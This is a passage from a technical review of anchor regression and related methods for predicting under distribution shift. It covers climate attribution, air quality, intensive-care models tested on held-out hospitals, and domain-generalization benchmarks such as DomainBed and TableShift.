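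### Global warming and natural variability

The Earth's surface warmed by about 0.76 °C between 1980 and 2019. Part of this warming could be internal variability, meaning slow climate fluctuations with no outside cause. The rest is the response to forcings, outside influences such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and changes in sunlight. The standard deviation of the unforced 40-year trend differs between climate models by up to a factor of ten. If the real climate fluctuates as much as the most variable models, a test for forced warming based on the less variable ones would overstate the evidence.

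Climate researchers had already used anchor regression to separate one forcing from another. *A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019) uses it to isolate the part of the climate's response that is due to the forcing of interest. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) predicts carbon dioxide forcing from temperature maps and finds that the prediction remains accurate under strong changes in solar forcing.

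In *Robust detection of forced warming in the presence of potentially large climate variability* (2021), Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues used internal variability as the anchor. Their linear model predicts the forced part of global warming in a given year from the temperatures in 2,592 cells of a world map. In simulations, the forced part can be estimated by averaging several runs of the same climate model, because the fluctuations from internal variability differ between runs and largely cancel. The anchor is a run's global temperature minus that average, smoothed over ten years. It is very hard to measure in the real world, but anchor regression needs it only to fit the model.

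The climate test used 14 climate models with low variability for training and models with high variability for testing. This design favours anchor regression, because the quantity used to sort the models also served as the anchor. The shift is partly planted, through the sorting, and partly natural, because the regional patterns of the fluctuations also differ between climate models.

From the training models to the test models, the error in estimating 40-year forced trends rose by 72–79% for traditional measures such as global mean temperature and by 35–43% for anchor regression. Noise also increased less with anchor regression. In simulations without forcing, the standard deviation of the 40-year trend in global mean temperature was 0.098 °C in the low-variability models and 0.179 °C in the high-variability models. For one of the two anchor fits, it was 0.072 °C and 0.104 °C. Measured by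 global mean temperature, the observed warming is therefore about 7.8 standard deviations in the low-variability models and 4.2 in the high-variability models. The anchor estimate of 0.8 °C is about 11 and 7.7 standard deviations, respectively.

For a wide range of settings, anchor regression had similar or sometimes lower error than the traditional measures on the training models. Among the best anchor fits, though, each further reduction in the correlation between the residuals and the anchor raised the error.

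Sippel and colleagues chose γ differently from the bike study. They rated every combination of γ and a ridge penalty on its error and on the correlation of its residuals with the anchor. They rescaled both ratings to run from 0 (the best value on the trade-off curve) to 1 (the worst), multiplied each by a subjective weight, and chose the combination whose larger weighted rating was smallest. With equal weights, a fit rated 0.3 on both is preferred to one rated 0.1 and 0.6. In one fit, a weight of 0.9 on the correlation led to a γ of 500. They chose γ and the ridge penalty using only the training models, so the selection did not bias the test errors downward.

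The fitted coefficients for the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where temperatures closely follow the global fluctuations, include negative values. When a fluctuation warms the whole globe, these regions warm too, and the negative coefficients protect the estimate by pulling it back down.

Applied to real temperatures, anchor regression attributes at least 85% of the warming to forcings at the 95% confidence level, assuming the variability of the median climate model. Using global mean temperature instead lowers this minimum to 76%. The gap is much wider under the most variable model, where the minimum is about 56% for anchor regression and as low as 10% for the traditional measures. When the main patterns of variability are doubled, the anchor regression estimate of warming is still more than two standard deviations above zero, even in the most variable model.

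These last figures come from applying the method and don't test it, because nobody can observe the forced part of real warming to check them against. Sippel and colleagues also note that the method may offer no extra protection if all climate models get the patterns of variability wrong in the same way.

### From one global number to a map

*Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (Durand, Varando and colleagues, 2024) extended the anchor penalty to models that predict many outcomes at once. The work is a partly independent check on anchor regression, because the team did not invent the method but was testing its own extension. They predicted the forced temperature change in every cell of the map instead of one global number. They trained on four climate models with low variability and tested on three with high variability, again with internal variability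 as the anchor.

| Penalty | R², training models | R², test models | Correlation of residuals with anchor, training | Correlation of residuals with anchor, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.157 | 0.419 |
| γ = 5 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.120 | 0.248 |
| γ = 100 | 0.487 | 0.533 | 0.096 | 0.123 |

With γ = 5, the unexplained variance rises by about 2% on the training models and falls by about 6% on the test models. Raising γ to 100 halves the remaining correlation with the anchor on the test models, but lowers accuracy on both groups. These results fit the theory quite well. The fluctuations in the test models are about 2.5 times as large as those in the training models, which corresponds to a γ of about 6 under the anchor theorem. A much higher γ protects against larger shifts than the test models contain, so accuracy falls without a matching benefit.

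The average hides regional differences. The penalty helped mostly in the northern hemisphere, especially near the North Pole, where temperatures fluctuate most. It made predictions worse where the unpenalised model was already accurate, and where the residuals moved in the opposite direction to the global fluctuation, as in central Africa. Durand and colleagues suggest using separate anchors for different regions. Two of the three test models (CNRM-CM6-1 and CNRM-ESM2-1) belong to the same family, so the results provide less independent evidence than three unrelated models would.

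### Air quality in an unseen season

Durand and colleagues also compared several methods on the same prediction task, which most of the studies above did not. They predicted ten measures of air quality from temperature and two measures of humidity, treating each season as an environment. They trained each model on two seasons, set its penalties using a third and tested it on the fourth. They report 24 combinations, but there are only 12 ways to assign the seasons if the order of the two training seasons does not matter, so the results are far from independent.

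One of the anchor methods builds on partial least squares (PLS), which first compresses the predictors into a few combinations closely related to the outcomes. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Method | Average error | Largest error | Better than plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear regression | 0.821 | 1.215 | – |
| CoRe | 0.817 | 1.187 | 21 of 24 |
| Anchor regression with ridge | 0.781 | 0.997 | 13 of 24 |
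| Anchor regression | 0.780 | 1.215 | 16 of 24 |
| Ridge regression | 0.770 | 0.997 | 17 of 24 |
| Anchor regression with PLS | 0.723 | 0.993 | 22 of 24 |
| IRM | 0.685 | 0.866 | 20 of 24 |

Anchor regression lowered the average error by 5%, but ordinary ridge regression, which ignores the seasons, lowered it by 6%. Adding the anchor penalty to ridge made its error slightly worse. The largest error was the same with and without the penalty, for both plain regression and ridge, even though the penalty should matter most in the worst case. Anchor regression with PLS did clearly better, but the comparison does not include PLS without the anchor, so the gain may come from the compression in PLS.

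CoRe beat plain regression in most combinations, but by only 0.5% on average. Durand and colleagues grouped the measurements only by binned outcome, because air data have no natural equivalent of two photographs of the same person. The resulting penalty is close to the within-class penalty that did not help Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen on photographs.

IRM had both the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error, which is unexpected given its theoretical problems. But its penalty weight was at most 1, a tiny fraction of the weight used for its Colored MNIST results, so this was not a test of strict invariance. Its advantage may come partly from shrinking the predictions towards a constant. Ridge regression also does this, and it also did better here than anchor regression.

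## Tests on intensive-care data from hospitals left out of training

Londschien and colleagues ran the largest test of anchor regression so far, using about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. In most other medical benchmarks, methods designed for unseen hospitals have done no better than ordinary training, so a clear gain here would be unusual.

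The models had four prediction tasks:

- the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead
- circulatory failure within 8 hours, meaning high lactate together with low blood pressure or treatment for it
- the logarithm of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, 24 hours ahead
- severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours

Each model used 100 to 200 features that summarise a patient's recent history, such as the average and trend of the heart rate over the past 8 hours and whether anyone measured it.

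| Database | Country | Patients | Observations followed by circulatory failure | Average log creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | USA | 188,257 | 17.8% | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-IV | USA | 65,204 | 13.2% | 0.27 |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III | USA | 27,337 | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| SICdb | Austria | 21,403 | 3.9% | 0.12 |
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | 9.3% | 0.22 |
| NWICU | USA | 22,969 | 15.1% | 0.25 |
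| PICdb (children) | China | 12,565 | 1.2% | −0.38 |
| Zigong (infections) | China | 2,583 | 4.6% | 0.05 |

The first six are the core databases. Londschien and colleagues tested on each of these with models trained on the other five. They set the last three aside in advance as the most different, because of their patients or missing measurements. For tests on those three, they trained models on all six core databases.

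MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital in Boston, which changed its recording software in 2008. When one is left out, the model still trains on the other, so the test hospital is not new to it. In the two Chinese databases, blood pressure is so rarely available that Londschien and colleagues had to use a looser definition of a patient without circulatory failure, so part of the shift there is a change in what the outcome means.

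### Anchor boosting

Besides linear anchor regression, the study introduces anchor boosting, which applies the anchor penalty to boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether the last creatinine value was above some threshold, and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It is popular for intensive-care data because it can capture thresholds and interactions that a linear model misses.

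If y contains the outcomes and f the current predictions, the anchor loss is

½‖y − f‖² + ½(γ − 1)‖P_A(y − f)‖².

With the database label as the anchor, P_A replaces each residual with the mean residual of its database. The gradient, which says how the loss changes with each prediction, is −(y − f) − (γ − 1)P_A(y − f). The Hessian, which says how the gradient itself changes, is Id + (γ − 1)P_A. The algorithm then works as follows:

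1. Predict the overall average for everyone.
2. For each observation, compute the negative gradient, which is its residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean residual of its database.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these numbers from the patient's features.
4. Keep the tree's leaves but replace their values with (MᵀHM)⁻¹Mᵀg, where M records which leaf each observation is in, H is the Hessian and g is the negative gradient.
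5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions, and return to step 2 until there are 1,000 trees.

Suppose γ = 5 and a patient's residual is +0.2, so the prediction is too low. If the mean residual in that patient's database is −0.1, the number in step 2 is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The next tree is fitted to lower this prediction, even though it is already too low, because predictions for that database are too high on average.

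Step 4 is a second-order update. Because the loss is quadratic, it gives the best possible values for the tree's existing leaves. An earlier proposal by Bühlmann lacked this step, and without it the predictions can overshoot by more each round when γ is large. For example, if a leaf contains exactly the observations from one database, all with a residual of 1, the average negative gradient at γ = 50 is 50. Adding a tenth of it raises the predictions by 5, so the residual becomes −4, and after the next round it is 16. The second-order update instead gives a leaf value of 1. In the study's trials without this update, boosting diverged whenever γ was 50 or more, even when each tree contributed a thousandth of its output or less.

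For yes-or-no outcomes, the model is a probit model, which converts a score f into a probability Φ(f), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its score residual is φ(f)/Φ(f) if the event happens and −φ(f)/Φ(−f) if it does not, where φ is the standard normal density. For a patient with a predicted risk of 6.7%, the score residual is 1.94 if the event happens and −0.14 if it does not. These residuals average to zero if 6.7% of such patients have the event. The loss is the usual negative log-likelihood plus ½(γ − 1)‖P_A r‖², where r contains the score residuals.

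Londschien and colleagues chose the probit model over the more common logistic one because they consider its anchor loss convex, which would rule out misleading local minima. The loss is convex for a single patient but not for every group of patients. A database of four patients, two with the event and two without, gives a counterexample at γ = 10. It is unclear whether this affected the fitted models.

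Anchor boosting has no proof of robustness comparable to the linear theorem, so the evidence for it is entirely empirical. A tree may reduce the penalty without making the model more reliable in a new hospital, for example by splitting on the pattern of missing measurements that identifies a database and correcting the mean residual there.

### Gains of one to three percent

The table shows the approximate reductions in mean squared error that Londschien and colleagues report for creatinine, compared with the same model at γ = 1.

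| Left-out database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| PICdb (children) | 3% | 1–3% |
| eICU, MIMIC-III | 1% | minor |
| HiRID, NWICU | 1% | none reported |
| SICdb, Zigong | none reported | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb, MIMIC-IV | none reported | none reported |

The children's hospital database was the only one on which both the tree and linear models clearly improved. If only distance from the training data mattered, the two should improve on roughly the same databases.

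For kidney injury, the measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model detects more events with fewer false alarms. Anchor boosting raised this area by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often the three set aside as most different. Londschien and colleagues call the improvement consistent in their abstract, but their detailed results support a weaker claim.

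These gains also come from curves of the error on the left-out database at many values of γ, so they measure what a well-chosen γ could achieve. A hospital without local data would have to choose γ without seeing the curve.

Shen and colleagues ran a much smaller test, training on 784 observations from four US regions in eICU and predicting the average heart rate of 67 patients in MIMIC-III on their third day in intensive care. DRIG improved on OLS, but anchor regression did not. The regions may have differed more in their variances than in their means, which would favour DRIG, but 67 patients are too few to conclude much.

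No one seems to have independently replicated the large study yet. Bühlmann, a co-inventor of anchor regression, is an author of both intensive-care tests. His keynote on such data, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Digital Health (and beyond)* (Bühlmann, 2026), introduces another method, Distributionally Robust Invariance Learning. *Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) compares anchor regression with other methods for monitoring how much blood the heart pumps per beat. Peters, Meinshausen and Heinze-Deml worked on it, so it is not independent either.

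Outsiders could repeat the work. Researchers who complete a short course can use eight of the nine databases, although two of these also need extra approval. The ninth requires a separate request. The software is public, and its documentation, *Anchor Boosting*, describes the loss that the software minimises. Computing power is not an obstacle, since training 1,000 trees on a million observations takes about a minute or less on a 32-core machine.

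### Converting errors into patients

A 1% reduction in squared error sounds negligible, and comparing errors across databases is misleading because some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. Errors differ between databases by much more than the penalty changes them. Londschien and colleagues therefore ask how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch.

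The researchers drew random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the left-out database, trained a model on each sample and repeated this 20 times. The equivalent number of patients is the sample size at which the median local model matches the model trained elsewhere. Suppose local models have an error of 0.200 with 1,000 patients and 0.198 with 2,000. A penalty that lowers the error of the model trained elsewhere from 0.200 to 0.198 then raises its equivalent number of patients from 1,000 to 2,000.

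In the best cases, which were boosting on MIMIC-III and the linear model on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, the penalty roughly doubled the equivalent number of patients. The MIMIC-III result is less impressive because the training data included later patients from the same hospital.

Collecting more outside data is the obvious alternative to a penalty. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, by an overlapping team, does this by training a single large model on 650,000 patient stays. According to Londschien and colleagues, quadrupling the outside data in that work helped about as much as doubling the local data. If the same rule held for their simpler models, anchor regression at its best would help about as much as quadrupling the outside data, with almost no extra effort.

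Converting the gains into equivalent numbers of local patients weakens the claim that the most distant hospitals benefit most. The children's hospital is clearly the most distant by this measure, since fewer than 100 local patients are enough to match any of the anchor models there. Its squared error falls the most, but its improvement in equivalent patients is relatively small. When a model is very poor for a hospital, it takes only a few more local patients to match even a 3% gain.

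### Why γ was hard to choose

Londschien and colleagues tried leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, which holds out each training database in turn and picks the γ with the lowest average error on the held-out databases. The chosen γ was usually between 1 and 4. They consider this reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most different ones. The choice is based only on differences among the five or six training databases, which are fairly similar to each other.

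The linear theorem's protected set limits the shift in every combination of the variables, including the outcome alone. Average log creatinine in the children's hospital is about 0.61 below the core average, while the core databases typically differ from that average by about 0.04. The children's hospital is therefore outside the set unless γ is at least about 200. A smaller γ can still reduce the error there, but the theorem does not bound it.

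Weighting each database by its number of observations makes this worse, because eICU and MIMIC-IV supply 72% of the core creatinine data. If all six databases counted equally, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise when sizes are very unequal, the typical difference would rise to about 0.06 and the required γ would fall to about 100.

Minimising the worst held-out error instead of the average does not solve the problem, because, as with the bike rentals, the largest error may come from noise rather than a shift.

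Prior knowledge about the size of future shifts isn't enough to choose γ either, because the best γ also depends on the ordinary penalty that shrinks the linear models' coefficients. When this penalty was made ten times stronger, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its value, although the hospitals and their shifts were the same. Londschien and colleagues know of no earlier work that observed or explained this. The two penalties seem to be partial substitutes, so an analyst has to tune them together.

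The pattern was less clear for boosting. The effect of γ looked similar with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trees, which suggests that the anchor penalty mostly affects the early trees.

### Diagnosis codes and other anchors

The database label is the natural anchor for a model that will move to a new database. But six labels can reveal at most five directions of shift, far fewer than the number of features. Londschien and colleagues also tried three finer anchors when predicting lactate:

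- the database combined with the year, hospital ward, type of insurance and type of admission
- the codes for a patient's diagnoses
- the patient's identity, which makes each patient a separate environment

Diagnosis codes violate the theory's assumption that the anchor comes from outside the system. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they partly depend on what happened during it, including the outcomes the model is meant to predict.

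With every anchor, including the diagnosis codes, some value of γ above 1 reduced the linear model's error on SICdb, NWICU and the children's hospital. Boosting gave similar but noisier results. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which would help hospitals that have no truly exogenous variable to use as an anchor.

The result also has a less favourable interpretation. If patient identities are as effective an anchor as database labels, part of the gain may have little to do with differences between hospitals. The penalty may also help by giving more weight to errors that persist throughout a patient's stay. Londschien and colleagues consider the choice of anchor subjective and would like a data-driven way to make it.

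The coefficients are not necessarily causal, whichever anchor is used, so a doctor should not interpret a drug's coefficient in such a model as the drug's effect.

### Outside data, local data or both

A hospital rarely has to rely on outside data for ever. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on how many local patients are available:

1. With very few, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged.
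2. With more, it should refit the outside model on its own patients.
3. With a great many, it should ignore the outside data and train its own model.

Refitting a linear model means minimising

(squared error on local patients) + α × (squared distance from the outside model's coefficients).

A large α keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones. For boosted trees, the method keeps every split and updates only the leaf values, because learning new splits takes more data. It computes a new value for each leaf from the local patients, without the anchor penalty, and takes a weighted average of the old and new values. With a weight of 0.8 on the old value, an old value of 0.30 and a new value of 0.10 give 0.26. Leaves that no local patient reaches keep their old values.

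For several core databases, the outside data remained useful until there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. The Amsterdam database, AUMCdb, gained about 1,400 patients a year, so a centre of that size would need about seven years to reach 10,000. Most individual hospitals would therefore spend a long time in the second regime.

For the children's hospital, a model trained on all the outside data predicted lactate or creatinine only as well as one trained on about 100 local patients. At the rate its database grew, the hospital would collect 100 patients with usable measurements in about one month for lactate and two for creatinine. Waiting a few months to train on its own patients would improve its predictions more than any choice of γ.

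Local patients also make γ easier to choose. In the second regime, Londschien and colleagues choose γ and the amount of refitting together by cross-validation on the local patients, so the hospital no longer has to guess how different it is from the others. Twenty-five patients are too few to determine γ precisely, but they provide direct information about the new hospital that the outside databases lack.

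Other intensive-care studies also suggest that training on local data helps. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models trained at a European hospital with models trained on MIMIC-IV on three tasks, and local models did better throughout. In predicting death, models transferred from the European hospital to MIMIC-IV lost between 6.45 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) for logistic regression and 11.5 for a neural network. These figures are not directly comparable with a change in squared error, but they suggest that transferring a model can reduce performance by much more than the few percent an anchor penalty recovers.

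Using local data also has drawbacks. Three Dutch hospitals already use a model that estimates the risk of readmission to intensive care, each with a version based on its own records. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this approach as slow, expensive and difficult for hospitals with little data. *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* adds that many units lack the digital infrastructure to build a model at all. These units could use a pretrained model unchanged, with lower accuracy, or adjust it with a small amount of local data. The anchor penalty is most useful to a unit that cannot yet make that adjustment, but such a unit has to accept a γ that someone else chose using data from other hospitals.

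## Benchmarks that compare many methods

Researchers who test their own method choose the data, the rival methods and how carefully to tune each one. A benchmark compares methods on the same data and tunes them all with equal care. In the main benchmarks for unseen environments, ordinary training on the pooled data has done about as well as the methods designed to improve on it, or better. These benchmarks include IRM and V-REx but hardly ever anchor regression or CoRe, so the results apply only indirectly to anchor regression and CoRe.

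### Image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each with several environments. In the PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained networks on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM and GroupDRO, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

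The benchmark used three rules to choose among the 20 combinations. The first picks the highest accuracy on spare images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn. The third uses images from the hidden environment, which a real user would not have, so it is called an oracle. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM | GroupDRO | Best of the nine |
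|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the hidden environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. On four widely used datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline, though the rival methods might also improve with the same techniques.

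V-REx was not among the nine methods in this first version. Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that the DomainBed comparisons do cover V-REx, and that no method systematically beats ordinary training.

DomainBed's networks are small and old by 2026 standards, but researchers are still trying to explain its result. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) starts from the observation that ordinary training sometimes outperforms methods designed to work in new environments.

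### Tabular data and causal features

Nastl and Hardt tested a more basic idea, that a model using only causes of the outcome should transfer better to new environments. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features of each by hand after consulting research on the subject. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, they divided the features like this:

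- Causal features include education, sex and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features also include obesity and diet, which can contribute to diabetes but may also change because of it.
- Anti-causal features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are consequences of diabetes.

They tuned each method with 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training environments.

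In all 16 tasks, models with access to every feature had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell no more than the causal models' did in new environments. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

Some of these comparisons are lopsided. For hospital mortality, the causal model had 5 features and the full model had 7,491. In seven tasks, the causal model did little more than predict the more common class for everyone. The arguably causal feature sets allow a fairer test, and the one for hospital mortality has 1,445 features. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these sets was indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so leaving out the non-causal features brought no visible gain in stability.

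Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three related methods. None of the five improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one of them.

The main exception was a task that involved predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Some models did better in the new environment without the feature that records which skill the question tests. But that skill almost certainly affects the answer, so the exception does not favour causal features either.

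These findings are consistent with the theory of anchor regression. With a finite γ, anchor regression keeps non-causal predictors and only changes their weights. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, which were similar to those of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal features gave the best predictions only after a strong shift.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues compared five methods in *When Shift Happens* (2025), using tasks from TableShift, the benchmark that also supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's data. The slides for their 2026 conference talk, *When Shifts Happen*, list different accuracies for three of the methods, with no explanation.

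| Method | Familiar, 2025 paper | New, 2025 paper | Familiar, 2026 slides | New, 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 85.22% | 77.00% | – | – |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.64% | 73.29% | 83.67% | 80.89% |
| GroupDRO | 78.40% | 72.28% | 82.48% | 79.64% |
| IRM | 71.17% | 64.89% | 67.65% | 65.48% |
| V-REx | 59.74% | 63.06% | – | – |

Ordinary training ranked first in both versions. But the 2025 figures are averages over five random combinations of settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage, as IRM did on Colored MNIST. The figures suggest that IRM and V-REx are risky to use untuned, but they are weaker evidence of how well either method can perform when tuned.

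The averages also qualify Nastl and Hardt's result slightly. The ordinary network, GroupDRO and V-REx were 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate in new environments with the arguably causal features than with all features. Boosted trees, the most accurate method, were 0.3 points better with all features.

The pattern is similar in intensive care. Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) found that methods meant to help models generalise to new hospitals brought no noticeable improvement, but training on data from more than one source did reduce the loss of accuracy.

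### Varied training data can replace a penalty

Zheng and Teng argue that ordinary training can do well in new environments when the training environments differ a lot from one another. The small model with a hidden confounder, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, shows how this can happen. If A equals +a or −a instead of +1 or −1, the OLS coefficient is

1 + 2/(2 + a²).

The estimated coefficient is 1.67 for a = 1 but only 1.18 for a = 3, much closer to the causal coefficient of 1. Anchor regression on the original data gives 1 + 2/(2 + γ), so setting γ = 9 has the same effect as collecting data from environments three times as far apart. A penalty is useful when the available environments are more alike than those where the model will be used. Neither a penalty nor data from more widely spaced environments protects against a kind of change absent from the training data.

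The same thing happens in DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. With settings chosen on the training environments, ordinary training and IRM both averaged about 52% accuracy over three tests, each of which hid a different environment. This average looks like guessing, but it combines very different results. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. When the 90% or the 80% environment is hidden, the training data include the 10% environment, so colour is almost useless in the pooled data and an ordinary network has to learn the digits' shapes. Label noise limits its accuracy to 75%. When the 10% environment is hidden, a network that relies on colour is right only about 10% of the time. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the reported result.

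### Many non-causal relationships are stable

Non-causal features are risky only if their relationship with the outcome changes. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out that this relationship hardly changed between environments for many of the study's non-causal features. It changed most for several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race in the income task and age in the public health coverage task. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that these features were misclassified or that there were unmeasured confounders. Either would mean that the study did not really test models built on stable causal mechanisms.

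This weakens the study as a test of causal theory but does not help an analyst much. Nastl and Hardt consulted the literature and a medical practitioner to choose causal features, and an analyst is unlikely to choose more carefully. Nastl and Hardt also tried adding or removing single features and tested 500 random subsets per task, and almost none of these beat using every feature.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case where causal features win. The outcome is

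y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r contains the others. In training s is 1, and in the new environment it is −1. (Oddly, the supposedly non-causal features enter the equation for y just as a cause would.)

A complete reversal is an extreme case. Suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance V. The model with all features has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, and the model with only x has 1 + s²V. Dropping the other features reduces the error only when s is below ½, so their relationship with the outcome has to lose more than half its strength, and many real shifts may be milder than that.

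A penalty can help even less when only the mix of cases changes and the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues find that in this setting, IRM and ordinary training reach the same solution as the data grow. Nastl and Hardt observe that if environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others. This holds if the weights depend only on the features. If they also depend on the outcome, for instance because patients with the same symptoms are more often sick at one clinic than at another, the best prediction can change.

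### Shifts in hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of both ordinary training and non-causal features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When such a confounder shifts, the distribution of the predictors, the distribution of the outcome and the relationship between the two can all change at once. If a method relies on one of them staying fixed, that assumption then fails. Extra features can help because they carry information about the confounder, even if they don't affect the outcome.

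In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the falling line, and IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. When they added summaries of each environment's X values, such as the mean and quantiles, as extra predictors, the regression recovered the rising line. Adding a feature related to the confounder further improved predictions in new environments. Unlike a hospital indicator, these summaries can be computed for a new hospital once it has enough patient records, even before any outcomes are known.

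The falling line is a wrong description of X's effect, but it can still be useful for prediction. In the earlier example where the anchor moved the hidden confounder, the most stable coefficient was 3 and the causal coefficient was 1.

The theorem behind the explanation is weaker than the simulation. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let φ stand for the features that a model extracts from X, Ŷ for its prediction and E for the environment. Reddy and colleagues state that, when a hidden confounder shifts and X causes Y or Y causes X,

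I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features give about the outcome within environments. The second is the part of the features' information that the final prediction loses. They conclude that a good model has to learn relationships specific to each environment, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *When Shift Happens*, repeats this.

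But the equation holds only if the features are exactly as informative within environments as in the pooled data. Suppose a confounder U is 0 in one hospital and 1 in another of equal size, with X = U and Y = X + U. In the pooled data, X determines Y, so it provides one bit of information about Y. Within each hospital, both variables are constant, so X provides no information about Y. Adding a little noise to each variable doesn't remove the difference.

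Some of the measurements are also puzzling. For the diabetes data, the paper estimates that the environment adds 2.13 units of information about the outcome once the predictors are known, which is more than the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome of one bit (0.69 in natural units). Hidden confounding is still a plausible reason why extra features help, but these estimates cannot show how much of the benchmark results it explains.

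### Why anchor regression and CoRe are missing

DomainBed's nine methods do not include anchor regression or CoRe, and neither do the comparisons by Nastl and Hardt or by Reddy and colleagues. One reason is that these benchmarks consist of classification tasks, while standard anchor regression predicts a number. Its penalty may also have almost nothing to correct in such tasks, as on the original Colored MNIST.

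CoRe needs several examples of the same object, but most of these datasets do not identify which images share one. The usual version of Rotated MNIST is ideal for CoRe because it shows the same 1,000 handwritten digits at several angles. For DomainBed, however, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each environment different digits, because they regard using the same digits in training and testing as leaking test data. DomainBed also makes copies of other images by cropping them, changing their colours or turning them grey. An analyst could group the copies of each image for CoRe, but DomainBed uses them only as additional training images.

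### Light sensors and blood-pressure waves

One recent comparison does include anchor regression. In a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Saengkyongam and colleagues study tasks where the outcome causes the predictors and the environment changes only the predictors. They propose penalties that need no outcomes from most environments. The first is

γ · bᵀVar(K)b,

where K contains the average predictors in each environment. It discourages reliance on combinations of predictors whose average varies between environments. If all environments are of equal size, have recorded outcomes and have the same average outcome, this is the anchor penalty under another name, and strength γ corresponds to γ + 1 in anchor regression. The advantage of the new version is that it can also learn from environments where nobody recorded the outcome.

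The experiment used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and several sensors. The task was to predict the brightness setting of one colour from six sensor readings. The environments were six brightness ranges of a second colour, which affects the sensor readings but not the outcome. Each run held out one range and included recorded outcomes for three to five of the others. Each method's settings were chosen by leaving out environments with recorded outcomes.

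Across six pairs of colours, the new penalty's error was lower than or similar to that of anchor regression, GroupDRO and pooled ridge regression. Its lead was largest when only three environments had outcomes, where it could use information that the other methods could not. The experiment used real equipment, but its shift is almost exactly the kind the theory covers, which makes the test favourable to the new penalty. Saengkyongam and colleagues also list DRIG among the baselines on their conference slides, but the February 2026 preprint does not include it.

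In their second test, Saengkyongam and colleagues predicted changes in stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat. They used data from 128 surgical patients and treated each patient as an environment. A network trained on simulated blood flow turned every eight seconds of the blood-pressure wave into 140 numbers, which a linear model used to make the predictions. They left out one patient at a time. They also subtracted each patient's averages from the data, because absolute values need calibration for each patient. This makes each patient's mean residual zero, so they could not include anchor regression in the comparison.

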